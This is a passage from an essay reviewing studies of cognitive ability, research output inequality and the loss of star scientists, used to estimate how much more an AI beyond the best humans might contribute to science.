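People with very high test scores are bound to look impressive beside the general public, so it is more useful to compare them with people who had already shown promise in science. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) surveyed 380 people from the third cohort, at an average age of 33.6, and 586 people who had been first- or second-year graduate students in leading American mathematics, engineering and physical science programmes in 1992. The second group was about two years older on average.

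| | Top 1 in 10,000 before age 13 | Elite graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 52% | 78% |
| At least one patent | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| Work as a scientist, engineer or university teacher | 46% | 69% |
| Full professors, among those on the tenure track at a top-50 university | 21.7% | 6.5% |

The people chosen by a single test in childhood held tenure-track posts at top-50 universities at about the same rate as the graduate students, even though the country's best departments had selected those students on their grades, references and research. Lubinski and colleagues found that 19% of the people who had qualified through the mathematics section of the childhood test, rather than the verbal one, held a patent. That is below the graduate students' rate but about 19 times the rate among American adults.

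It is less clear how much the results show about the value of extra ability, because the graduate students were extremely able too. The study mostly compares two ways of finding able people. High test scores predicted unusual success, but not necessarily in science. Less than half of the high scorers had gone into science, engineering or university teaching, and many of the others had become doctors, lawyers or executives. Nearly everyone in the two groups who earned more than $250,000 a year was a high scorer.

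A second sample provides a check. Duke University's Talent Identification Program had found 259 children at the same level, and Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, looked at their careers by age 40. Lubinski and Benbow set the results beside those of the 320:

| | Duke (259 people) | SMPY (320 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 16.3% | 22.5% |
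| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 39% | 24% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% |

The overall pattern held up, though the details vary a lot. The tenure figures represent about 11 people at Duke and 24 in SMPY, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

The tenure figures are also less impressive next to those of the less selective cohorts. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, followed SMPY's first two cohorts for four decades and found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, almost the same as the 4.3% in the Duke sample, whose members had scored far higher. The Duke group was about ten years younger, and the two studies may have defined major research universities differently, so this doesn't overturn the comparison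 within cohorts. But it does suggest that moving from the top 1% to the top one in 10,000 brings a modest benefit for some outcomes, and that a few hundred people are too few to measure that benefit well.

### Older samples, and how much depends on opportunity

The best-known study of this kind began around 1920, when the psychologist Lewis Terman selected 1,528 Californian children who scored in about the top 1% on an intelligence test. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez scored below his cut-off and later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, while none of the children he selected won a Nobel Prize. People often cite this as evidence for a threshold above which higher intelligence adds little to achievement.

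The lack of Nobel laureates among Terman's 1,528 children is weak evidence that very high scorers are no more likely than others to reach the top of science. If one American in a million of that generation won a Nobel Prize in science, and Terman's children were 100 times as likely as others to win one, the expected number of winners among them would still be only 0.15. Lubinski and Benbow point out that Terman's test was highly verbal, and they think a test of mathematical reasoning would have picked out both of the future laureates he missed. The searches by the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) found at least one child who reached the highest level, the mathematician Terence Tao, who at 31 won the Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics.

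Around 1950, the psychologist Anne Roe gave specially difficult tests to 64 eminent American scientists. She estimated that their median verbal score was equivalent to an IQ of roughly 166, and the lowest to about 121. The conversion to IQ is rough, and because she tested only eminent scientists, we can't tell from her results how many equally able people achieved nothing. Still, the results suggest that eminent scientists tend to score very high, though some don't.

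The older samples are most informative about opportunity. Lubinski and colleagues compare the share of people with doctorates in three studies of children in the top 1%:

| Study began | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 (Terman) | 27% | 4% |
| 1960 (Project Talent) | 30% | 5% |
| 1970s (SMPY's first two cohorts) | 28% | 24% |

The men's rate barely changed in half a century, while the women's rose about sixfold. All three studies selected the top 1%, so greater ability probably doesn't explain the women's rise. Universities and employers had become far more open to women. A measured link between ability and achievement therefore depends partly on what a society allows able people to do.

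Erik Hoel makes a related objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged*. According to a reader of the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, Hoel complains that the researchers did more than observe the top one in 10,000. About 95% of this group had some form of accelerated schooling, so special treatment may explain much of their later success. This is a good reason to distrust the comparisons with the general public. It is a weaker objection to comparing the top and bottom quarters of the top 1%, because both were in the same programme, although the highest scorers may have received more help. Lubinski and Benbow would agree with part of the objection, since they think special teaching helps talent develop markedly better.

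### Becoming a scientist and excelling as one

Greater ability could lead to more discoveries by making people more likely to become researchers or by making researchers better at their work. The difference matters for AI because a company can assign an AI to research, whereas a gifted child may choose to become a lawyer. If high scores mainly helped people get into research, the studies would be weak evidence of how much greater ability improves the research itself.

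Most of the SMPY outcomes reflect both entry and success. A doctorate depends largely on entry, while tenure at a top university and patents require both. Lubinski and Benbow report that higher scorers still did better among people with the same level of education from universities of similar quality, so a high score probably continues to help after admission.

A study of students already admitted to graduate school seems at first to show the opposite. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (2020), McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow followed 714 graduate students from leading American science and engineering programmes, about half of them women, for 25 years from 1992. By around age 50, 152 of them (21%) had become leaders in their fields. Leaders included tenured professors at research-intensive universities, people with at least 75 publications and people with at least 20 patents. The leaders'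 scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance test for graduate school, did not differ significantly from the others'.

But the GRE was far too easy for these students. Among the men, 29% of the future leaders and 30% of the others had the highest possible mathematics score, so the test could not have distinguished very good mathematicians from extraordinary ones. Admission also hides the effect of ability. A department that accepts someone with a lower score usually does so because of other strengths, such as research experience, which will also help later. So among the people it admits, ability will seem to matter less than it really does.

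McCabe and colleagues found differences in other traits. In their mid-thirties, male leaders worked 56.5 hours a week, compared with 49.4 for the other men, and female leaders worked 51.9, compared with 46.0 for the other women. In graduate school, leaders of both sexes had described themselves as more confident and dominant. The male leaders also had stronger scientific interests. Some of these smaller differences may be due to chance, because the researchers compared over 100 traits for each sex and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about half a dozen "significant" results for each sex.

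The long hours may be partly a result of success, since a new professor running a laboratory has little choice about working them. *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems* found that each extra weekly hour of research was associated with 3.8% higher odds of an academic being a top performer, which compounds to about 45% over ten hours. An AI doesn't get tired or take holidays, so it would have this advantage over people even if its thinking were no better than theirs.

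### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The best evidence on people near the top comes from mathematics. Each year, countries send up to six high school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad to solve six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Almost everyone in the sample was already among the best young mathematicians in their country, so if intelligence stopped mattering above an IQ of 120, their scores should make no difference to what they later achieved.

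Achievement rose with test score across the whole range. Comparing people from the same country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. When they controlled for the country's income level instead of the country itself, the figures were about 2.7% and 4.5%. At those rates, a competitor who scored ten points more than another would on average have about 1.3 times the publications and 1.55 times the citations. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

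However, these figures cover all competitors, only 22% of whom got a doctorate in mathematics. Ten more points also raised the chance of getting one by 10 or 11 percentage points, so some of the extra output comes from more people becoming mathematicians.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Agarwal and Gaule measure output as the natural logarithm of one plus the number of publications. Competitors from high-income countries averaged 0.53, and 26% of them had a doctorate in mathematics. If only people with doctorates publish, their average must be about 0.53 / 0.26, or 2. Raising the share with doctorates by 11 percentage points would then raise the overall average by 0.11 × 2 = 0.22. The total increase for ten points is 0.27, so entry into mathematics accounts for about four-fifths of it.

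The same calculation for citations also gives about four-fifths. The remainder is equivalent to one mathematician producing roughly 1.2 times the publications and 1.35 times the citations of another who scored ten points lower. This assumes that the extra people who enter are as productive as the rest, which may be wrong, and using logarithms plays down the largest differences. Even so, the result is a reason not to read the headline figures as the effect of ability on research itself.

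The effect is much larger for the rarest achievements:

| | Share of all competitors | Increase for ten more points | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 10 percentage points | about half |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 1 percentage point | about the same size |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.3 percentage points | one and a half times |

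Agarwal and Gaule also compared people who all had doctorates in mathematics, which removes the effect of who enters the field. Among them, Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten best mathematics departments. So results on a test that teenagers take in a few hours predict later achievement even among highly trained mathematicians, most strongly at the very top.

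The number 50 is imprecise, because the 0.2% of competitors who won Fields Medals are only about nine people. The comparison included 145 gold medallists with doctorates, so one more or one fewer prize would change their rate by 0.7 percentage points. The Fields Medal also goes only to mathematicians under 40, which favours people who start early, as Olympiad competitors do. And a gold medal can attract good teachers and offers from the best universities, which may help the winner whether or not the medal reflects greater ability.

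Where competitors came from also made a large difference. With the same score, a competitor from a low-income country was about 15 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than one from a high-income country, and had about 29% fewer publications and 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these last two gaps as 34% and 56%, but those figures are differences in logarithms. Coming from a low-income country reduced output about as much as scoring 12 points lower at the Olympiad, which is more than one standard deviation among competitors. Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of this is due to worse universities, the need for a better-paid career or differences in how competitors trained.

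### Results from whole populations

Army and school records, unlike studies of prodigies, cover people of all abilities. In Finland, Philippe Aghion and colleagues matched men's scores on an army entrance test with patent records. According to Agarwal and Gaule's summary, men with higher visual-spatial scores were more likely to become inventors, but the correlation was fairly weak. An American study found a similar link between mathematics scores at about age nine and becoming an inventor. It also found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

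Even a weak correlation can mean large differences in the chance of rare outcomes. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of about 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science, which means that differences in ability account for less than 4% of the variation in achievement. If both follow bell curves, a person of average ability would have about a 0.08% chance of being among the top one in 1,000 for achievement. For a person four standard deviations above average in ability, the chance would be about 11 times as high, but still under 1%. The 0.19 figure may be too low, because the studies behind it mostly used a questionnaire about people's own achievements and left out samples of gifted people.

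A 2023 study by the sociologist Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues offers the most striking apparent evidence of a plateau. It covered about 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the population average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in earnings.

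Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able high earners are, not how much able people earn, so their result does not show that ability stops helping at an IQ of about 115. If the correlation between ability and earnings were 0.4 throughout, for example, the top 1% of earners would average only about 1.1 SDs above the mean in ability, even though expected earnings would keep rising with ability. A constant correlation could therefore explain the modest average at the top, but not why average ability levels off among the highest earners. Luck, family connections and a taste for highly paid work probably matter more in that group. These factors need not matter in the same way for scientific discovery, and many of the ablest people choose careers, including research, that pay less than finance.

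In four larger, representative cohorts from the United States and Britain, totaling 48,558 people, most outcomes in education, work and health either improved at a steady rate with ability measured in youth or had almost no relationship to it. Where the relationship did curve, the bend was nearly always too slight to matter in practice.

### Whether there is a threshold

Differences in IQ above 120 still matter, at least for the outcomes that SMPY and the Olympiad study measured. Wai and Brown reach a similar conclusion about creativity more generally. Several of the studies that reported a threshold above which IQ stops mattering were small, and they disagreed about where it was. Larger studies and reviews failed to find one.

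A weaker version of the hypothesis is that ability may be necessary for great achievement but not sufficient. Wai and Brown describe studies in which people with below-average reasoning scores in childhood rarely went on to great creative achievements, but neither did many people with high scores. This weaker version fits the results above, and it doesn't imply that extra ability is useless beyond some point.

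High scorers may achieve more because universities act as gatekeepers. If the best graduate programmes only admit people with very high scores, those people will get better supervisors, equipment and colleagues, and will achieve more even if their ability makes no difference after admission. The Olympiad calculation suggests that admission matters a great deal. But Agarwal and Gaule's gold medallists did better than other graduates of the top ten departments, so admission is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

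Returns to ability could also shrink gradually, without any threshold. The SMPY results can't rule this out, because SAT points, like IQ points, may not be equal steps of ability, and using harder or easier problems could make a straight-line relationship between scores and achievement curve in either direction. The studies do show that average achievement kept rising with rank on the test, and that the differences were larger for rarer achievements.

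### Above the range that anyone has tested

People in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) samples are, on average, well below the level of the best living people, so their achievements don't directly show what an AI more capable than the best people could do. The top one in 10,000 includes a few of the greatest living mathematicians, but also many competent lawyers. On the bell curve, the average member of this group is about four standard deviations above the population average, compared with about 6.3 for the best person alive.

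The Olympiad covers a higher range of ability. About 8% of the competitors in Agarwal and Gaule's sample won gold, or roughly 19 people a year, which is one for every six or seven million births. If everyone in the world had the chance to compete, that rarity would correspond to about five standard deviations above average. Most children never get the chance, so the real level is probably lower, but the gold medalists are still some of the best young problem-solvers in the world. Even among them, there is no sign that higher scores stop helping.

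The link between people's test scores and their later achievements is not a reliable guide to what an AI could achieve. Test scores predict achievement partly because people who score highly also tend to have other qualities, such as curiosity, persistence and a feel for which problems are worth solving. Developers could train an AI to solve competition problems extremely well without giving it those qualities to the same degree, and its score would then overstate its research ability. A score could also understate that ability, because an AI might be much better than people at a kind of research that no human test measures.

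Several of the outcomes also measure success in a competition rather than progress in science. A university with one post will fill it whether the best candidate is slightly or vastly better than the next. If every applicant became more able, the number of tenured professors would stay the same, but the number of discoveries might rise a lot. The Fields Medal is similarly limited to between two and four people every four years. A small advantage in ability could therefore bring a large advantage in prizes without a comparable increase in discoveries.

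Publications, patents and citations are somewhat better in this respect, because their number can grow. Among mathematicians, the Olympiad figures imply that almost one SD of extra ability, measured among elite competitors, goes with perhaps a fifth more papers and a third more citations. If an AI's advantage brought gains of only that size, it would be a better mathematician but would not transform mathematics. However, these figures are averages, and a few researchers produce a large share of the most important work. The fiftyfold difference in Fields Medals suggests that the ablest people are far more common among those few.

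## How unequal research output is, and why

A small share of researchers writes a large share of all scientific papers. The statistician Alfred Lotka measured this in 1926. As Coile (1977) recounts in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, he counted the publications of chemists in an index covering 1907 to 1916, and the contributions of physicists in a book of historical tables. In both cases, the number of people fell with the square of the number of contributions:

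authors with n papers ≈ authors with one paper / n²

Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, gives a more general version in which the power is often close to 2 but can vary by field. With a power of exactly 2, about 60% of authors have a single paper. Suppose that 10,000 people in some field have written one each:

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers by these authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
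| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 3,333 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

If nobody in the field has written more than 100 papers, it has about 16,350 authors. Fewer than 6% of them have written ten or more, and they wrote about 45% of all the papers.

These are counts of papers, regardless of quality. Many people with one paper were students who then left research, so part of the inequality reflects how long people worked rather than how well.

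### Shockley's multiplied abilities

It is fairer to compare people who all have research jobs. William Shockley did this in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) and found that output was still very unequal in large government, industry and university laboratories. In a typical case that Zener describes in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968), more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

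Shockley thought that publishing a paper takes about eight abilities. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. Someone who is hopeless at any one of these publishes nothing, however good they are at the rest. So Shockley multiplied the abilities together:

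output = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

If a researcher's output is the product of eight abilities, a person who is 50% better than a colleague at each one will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. If output depended on the average of the eight abilities, the same person would produce only 1.5 times as much.

The model also explains the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. So the logarithm of output roughly follows a bell curve, which means output itself is roughly lognormally distributed. Each extra SD therefore multiplies output by a fixed amount, rather than adding a fixed amount as it would on an ordinary bell curve.

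For example, suppose that being one SD above average in an ability makes a person 1.5 times as good at it, and that the eight abilities are independent. One SD of overall output is then a factor of 1.5^√8, or about 3.1:

| SDs above the median in output | Share of researchers at or above | Output compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 31 times |
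| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 98 times |

The most productive tenth of researchers would do about 45% of the work, even without anyone being extraordinary at any one thing. If the abilities tend to go together, output varies even more. If they were perfectly correlated, so that someone good at one was always equally good at the others, a researcher one standard deviation better would produce 26 times as much.

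A small edge in ability could bring a large gain in research output. An AI one standard deviation above the best researcher would produce at least three times as much as that researcher, who might already produce 100 times as much as the median researcher. An AI only 10% better than the best researcher at each of the eight abilities would produce 2.1 times as much as that researcher.

However, extending the model past the top of the human range is risky. Some of the factors are chances of getting past a hurdle, such as recognising a good result when it appears, and a chance can't exceed 100%. If the best researcher already got past each of the eight hurdles 90% of the time, an AI that never failed would produce only 2.3 times as much. Submitting papers is limited in this way, though there is no obvious limit on thinking of good problems.

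An AI's abilities may also be uneven. If it were twice as good as the best researcher at four of the eight abilities and half as good at the other four, its output would be no higher than that researcher's. It would not need to be better than people at some of the abilities, such as persistence after a rejection letter.

### What the shape of the distribution can tell us

Heavy tails, where a few people account for much of the total, may not be unique to science. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) collected 198 samples totaling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They tested whether each sample's results fitted a bell curve or a power law, the family of curves that Lotka's law belongs to. For researchers, they counted articles in the top five journals of 54 fields over nine and a half years. The power law fitted better in every field. In agriculture,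 a bell curve predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have ten or more articles, but 460 did.

The bell curve was a weak alternative to test against, though. The agricultural authors averaged 1.9 articles with an SD of 2.5, and a bell curve with those values would give more than a fifth of them fewer than zero articles. O'Boyle and Aguinis also included only people with at least one article in a top journal, which removes most of the lower end of the range. Some of their other measures have little to do with ability. They found that 173 members of the US House of Representatives had served more than 13 terms, when a bell curve would predict 13 members, but sitting politicians have many advantages over challengers.

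Beck, Beatty and Sackett made a broader objection in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014). They list seven conditions for a fair measure, including that it cover the full range of workers, a fixed period and comparable jobs. A bell curve fitted better where measures came closer to meeting these conditions, so they concluded that large departures from it are often artefacts of measurement. But one of the conditions is that a measure should reflect behaviour. That makes more sense for a manager who wants to judge employees fairly than for someone asking how much science gets done, since two chemists may behave almost identically while only one makes a discovery.

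Aguinis later revised the claim about power laws. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared how well seven curves fit 229 samples. A pure power law fit best in only five. In three-quarters of the samples, the best-fitting curve still had a long tail, but it eventually fell off faster than a power law's. The lognormal fit best in 13, nine of which were research fields, including mathematics, genetics and statistics.

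The lognormal may be more common in research than this, because in 41 of the 54 research fields the statistical comparison didn't identify a single best curve. Joo and colleagues broke these ties with a rule that favors less flexible curves, which counts against the lognormal. They argue that each shape indicates a particular cause, and they attribute lognormal output to feedback, where past output makes future output easier. But Shockley's model produces the same curve without feedback, so a lognormal distribution doesn't show which explanation is right.

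### Cumulative advantage and shared credit

The feedback explanation is usually called cumulative advantage. A researcher who succeeds early can win a grant more easily. The grant pays for staff and equipment, which lead to more papers and the next grant. Small differences at the start, including accidental ones, can grow very large this way.

A bag of coloured balls shows how large a gap early luck can create. The bag starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. After many draws, there is a one in five chance that one colour makes up at least 90% of the balls, although neither colour was better. If grants worked like this, one of two equally able scientists could easily end up with nine times the funding of the other.

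Teams add to the inequality. If ten junior researchers each write two papers a year and the head of their laboratory signs all of them, the head will have 20 papers a year. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every co-author full credit, so this would appear in their data as a tenfold difference in performance. The head may well be an excellent scientist, but the tenfold figure comes from the way the laboratory assigns credit.

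### The factor Q and the timing of the best paper

Comparing papers by the same person is one way to separate lasting differences between scientists from luck. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this for 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured each paper by the citations it received in its first ten years.

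Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. For someone with 50 papers, the first, the 25th and the last each had a one in 50 chance of being the most cited. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, whereas John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had made him retire. Top papers tend to come in the first 20 years of a career. But when the researchers shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, they got the same pattern, so the timing depends only on how many papers people write at each stage.

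If every paper were an equally good lottery ticket, physicists would differ only in how many tickets they had. This didn't fit, because some physicists' ordinary papers consistently got more citations than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

citations = Q × p

where Q is fixed for each scientist and p is drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Both turn out to be roughly lognormal. From the variances they report, one SD of luck multiplies a paper's citations by about 2.6, while one SD of Q multiplies them by about 1.6. Differences between scientists account for less than a fifth of the variation in citations, measured on a logarithmic scale.

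Q still matters a lot over a career, because it multiplies every paper. With 100 papers, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, and a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect about 250. Doubling the number of papers would raise either figure by only 20–25%. Under the model, the first physicist would need roughly 400,000 papers, or about 4,000 careers' worth, for an even chance of matching the second one's best. This calculation extrapolates the luck curve far beyond any data, but it shows that quantity can be a poor substitute for quality when only the best result counts.

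Calling p "luck" may be misleading, because p covers everything that varies between one person's papers, including how promising each problem was. Any consistent skill at choosing promising problems would count towards Q. Since Q varies much less than p, even leading physicists seem to have only a limited ability to tell which projects will succeed. An AI that could predict this would have an enormous advantage, if such prediction is possible.

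Q is stable over a career, but it isn't clear that it measures ability. For 95% of 823 physicists with 50 or more papers, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers was no larger than chance could produce. Dividing credit unevenly among co-authors, or leaving out individual collaborators, changed the results little. But a famous name and a post at a rich university can also last for decades, and these could keep Q stable too. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far Q depends on a scientist's education or institution, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did.

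Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, goes further and argues that talent may not be needed to explain the pattern. He simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. They mostly copied citations from the reference lists of recent papers, and were more likely to copy a citation if the cited author was already well known. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, which would happen only about 0.2% of the time if citations were random. Real scientists do copy citations, as shown by a made-up reference in a publisher's template that was cited 400 times.

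In an earlier paper, *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), Simkin calculated that the correlation between a high Q and a Nobel Prize in Sinatra's data is only 0.19, and concluded that Q reflects marketing ability more than quality. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found that the timing of a person's greatest success is also random in creative work outside science, but Simkin points out that the number of ratings a book gets has almost no correlation with how highly readers rate it.

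As with test scores, though, a weak correlation can go with a large difference in rare outcomes. Five of the 25 physicists with the highest Q (20%) had won a Nobel Prize, compared with less than 1% of the whole sample, which makes them about 23 times as likely to be laureates. Simkin's own figures for mathematics are similar. A list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists includes only six of 22 Abel Prize winners and leaves out Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. But those six are 27% of the winners, while under 1% of all mathematicians made the list. Citations seem to be a fairly good guide to where the best work is concentrated, even if they are a poor guide to any one person's work. Fame may also have influenced the prize committees, so these figures are not clean evidence of ability.

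### "10x" programmers

Experiments with programmers avoid most of the problems with assigning credit, since each person does the same task alone. The idea that the best are ten times as productive comes largely from a 1968 study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant. Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development* reports that the study's best professional programmers wrote their code about 20 times as fast as the worst, and found and fixed errors over 25 times as fast. Years of experience made no difference. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls the tenfold difference one of the most replicated results in software engineering.

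The 1968 figures have serious weaknesses. Derek Jones, who writes about the evidence behind software engineering, notes that much of the gap came from the techniques people used. According to a post for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, none of the studies usually cited controlled for expertise or training, which years on the job measure only crudely.

Comparing the best with the worst is also a problem because the ratio depends on how many people take part. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reanalyses data from Lutz Prechelt's comparison of seven programming languages and finds a ratio of 2.55 between the 75th and 25th percentiles. If programmers' speeds followed a lognormal distribution with that spread, the best of a dozen would typically be about ten times as fast as the worst, and the best of 100 more than 30 times as fast, even though the underlying spread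 is the same. The paper concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, though some of that gap may come from the languages they used.

Differences that come from the bottom of the range don't show how much better than the best human an AI could be. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) reports a Software Engineering Institute study in which most of the variation in programmers' results came from a few very low ones. This is similar to Katja Grace's example of a yard of rocket cars, where the range is wide because some of the cars are broken.

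The evidence for programmers therefore supports a difference of perhaps two to four times between ordinary and good workers, not a reliable ten. But the tasks in these experiments took hours or days, and tested only a few of the abilities a long project needs. If Shockley was right, the gaps should grow when people also have to choose what to build and notice when a plan is failing. Short experiments can't test this, and with records of long projects it is again hard to tell who deserves the credit.

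### What a heavy tail implies about the edge

One objection to the argument from Einstein is that he may have been far more able than his rivals. Shockley's model partly answers this, because in it someone slightly better at each of several things can achieve far more. Small differences in ability could therefore produce very unequal output. If they do, a small advantage over the best people could greatly increase what is achieved.

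How much more an AI above the human range would achieve depends on the gain from each SD, and the measured gains are smaller than those in Shockley's example. Among mathematicians, almost one SD of Olympiad score went with about a third more citations per person. Among the physicists Sinatra studied, one SD of Q went with about 60% more citations per paper. Q is calculated from the citations themselves, so it reflects every lasting influence on them, from ability to reputation, and one SD of ability alone probably adds less. Even at 60% per SD, an AI would have to be about five SDs above the best physicist for its papers to receive ten times as many citations. The figure would be lower if the sample had included physicists who left research early, because the full range of Q is probably wider.

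If a few researchers far outstrip the rest mostly because of how credit is assigned, the gap is very weak evidence of how much greater ability adds to science, because whoever finishes first gets most of the citations even in a close race. An AI that always won such races would have an outstanding record but might barely change the rate of discovery. If the gap mostly reflects luck, the best way to get more breakthroughs is to make more attempts, which favours running many copies of an AI over building a more intelligent one.

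Some forecasting models rely on AI researchers' estimates of how much more a top colleague contributes than a median one, and those estimates may also mix up ability, credit and luck. Publication records can't separate the three, because a paper doesn't show whether someone else would soon have made the same discovery. A better test is what happens to a field when it suddenly loses one of its most productive scientists.

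## What happens to a field when top scientists arrive or leave

A scientist's counterfactual contribution is what the world would have discovered later, or not at all, without that person. Two scientists with 100 papers each can look equally accomplished, even if other researchers would have reached one's results within a year and needed 20 years to reach the other's.

Economists try to measure the difference by studying events that removed or added top scientists for reasons unrelated to their research. If a field declines after a scientist retires or changes university, the departure may not be the cause, since the scientist may have left because the good problems had run out. A fatal heart attack is useful to study because it doesn't depend on the state of the field. Expulsions by a government and migrations after the collapse of a state are also useful, as long as they affected some fields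 or departments much more than others.

### What coauthors lose when a star dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. They chose the 112 from a list of 10,349 scientists, about 5% of the profession, who had unusually large grants, many citations or patents, or major honours. On average, each of the 112 had 47 coauthors on the staff of American medical schools. The researchers matched nearly every coauthor with a similar scientist whose own eminent collaborator was still alive, and compared the two groups' papers, giving more weight to those in highly cited journals.

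After the death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group, or about 5% excluding papers they had written with the star. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of recovering, so grief is an unlikely cause. Interrupted projects can't explain much of the fall, because on average the coauthors had last published with the star nine years before the death.

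Estimates by Azoulay and colleagues imply that the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6% or 7% for the rest. Working in the same institution as the star made no difference. Coauthors also lost no more when the star had sat on grant committees, so lost access to money doesn't seem to explain the decline. The researchers conclude that the stars had supplied ideas that nobody else replaced.

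A 5% loss is small for any one coauthor, but across 47 coauthors it equals the total output of about two and a half of them. The field also loses the papers the star would have written.

### Who fills the gap

Coauthors depend on a star most, so their losses don't show that the whole field suffered. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, therefore studied everyone working on the star's topics. Their sample was 452 deaths, some sudden and some after long illnesses. For each recent paper from a dead star's laboratory, they used software from the US National Library of Medicine to find the papers closest in subject. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields, which they compared with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

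Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. These other scientists wrote almost nine-tenths of the papers to begin with, so the total went up by about 5%, although that increase could be due to chance. The extra papers were disproportionately good ones, at least as judged by later citations:

| Rank of the paper by citations, among all biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators after the star's death |
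|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Only the last three changes are clearly different from zero.

Most of the growth came from outsiders, not from the star's old rivals. The outsiders worked on the field's central questions but drew on research from elsewhere. Many had probably stayed away before because they saw little point in competing with a dominant figure. Outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, but by only 4% after the deaths of the others. Very few stars could have blocked newcomers directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on a grant committee in their last five years and three more had edited a journal.

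These results do not establish that leading scientists hold their fields back. The newcomers wrote more in the dead star's field but less in others, so their total output did not rise. The counts also leave out the star's own papers, so a field whose count held steady still lost the papers the star would have written. Citations partly measure attention, and some of the attention that a famous scientist attracted must go to someone else. The growth was also largest where the star's work had already been losing momentum.

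The two studies are compatible. If coauthors permanently lost 5–8% of their output and newcomers only moved from other fields, science as a whole published slightly less after a star's death, even though the star's own field may have published slightly more. It is unclear whether the newcomers' better-cited papers made up for this.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, among them Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost no one. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used these differences between departments in several studies.

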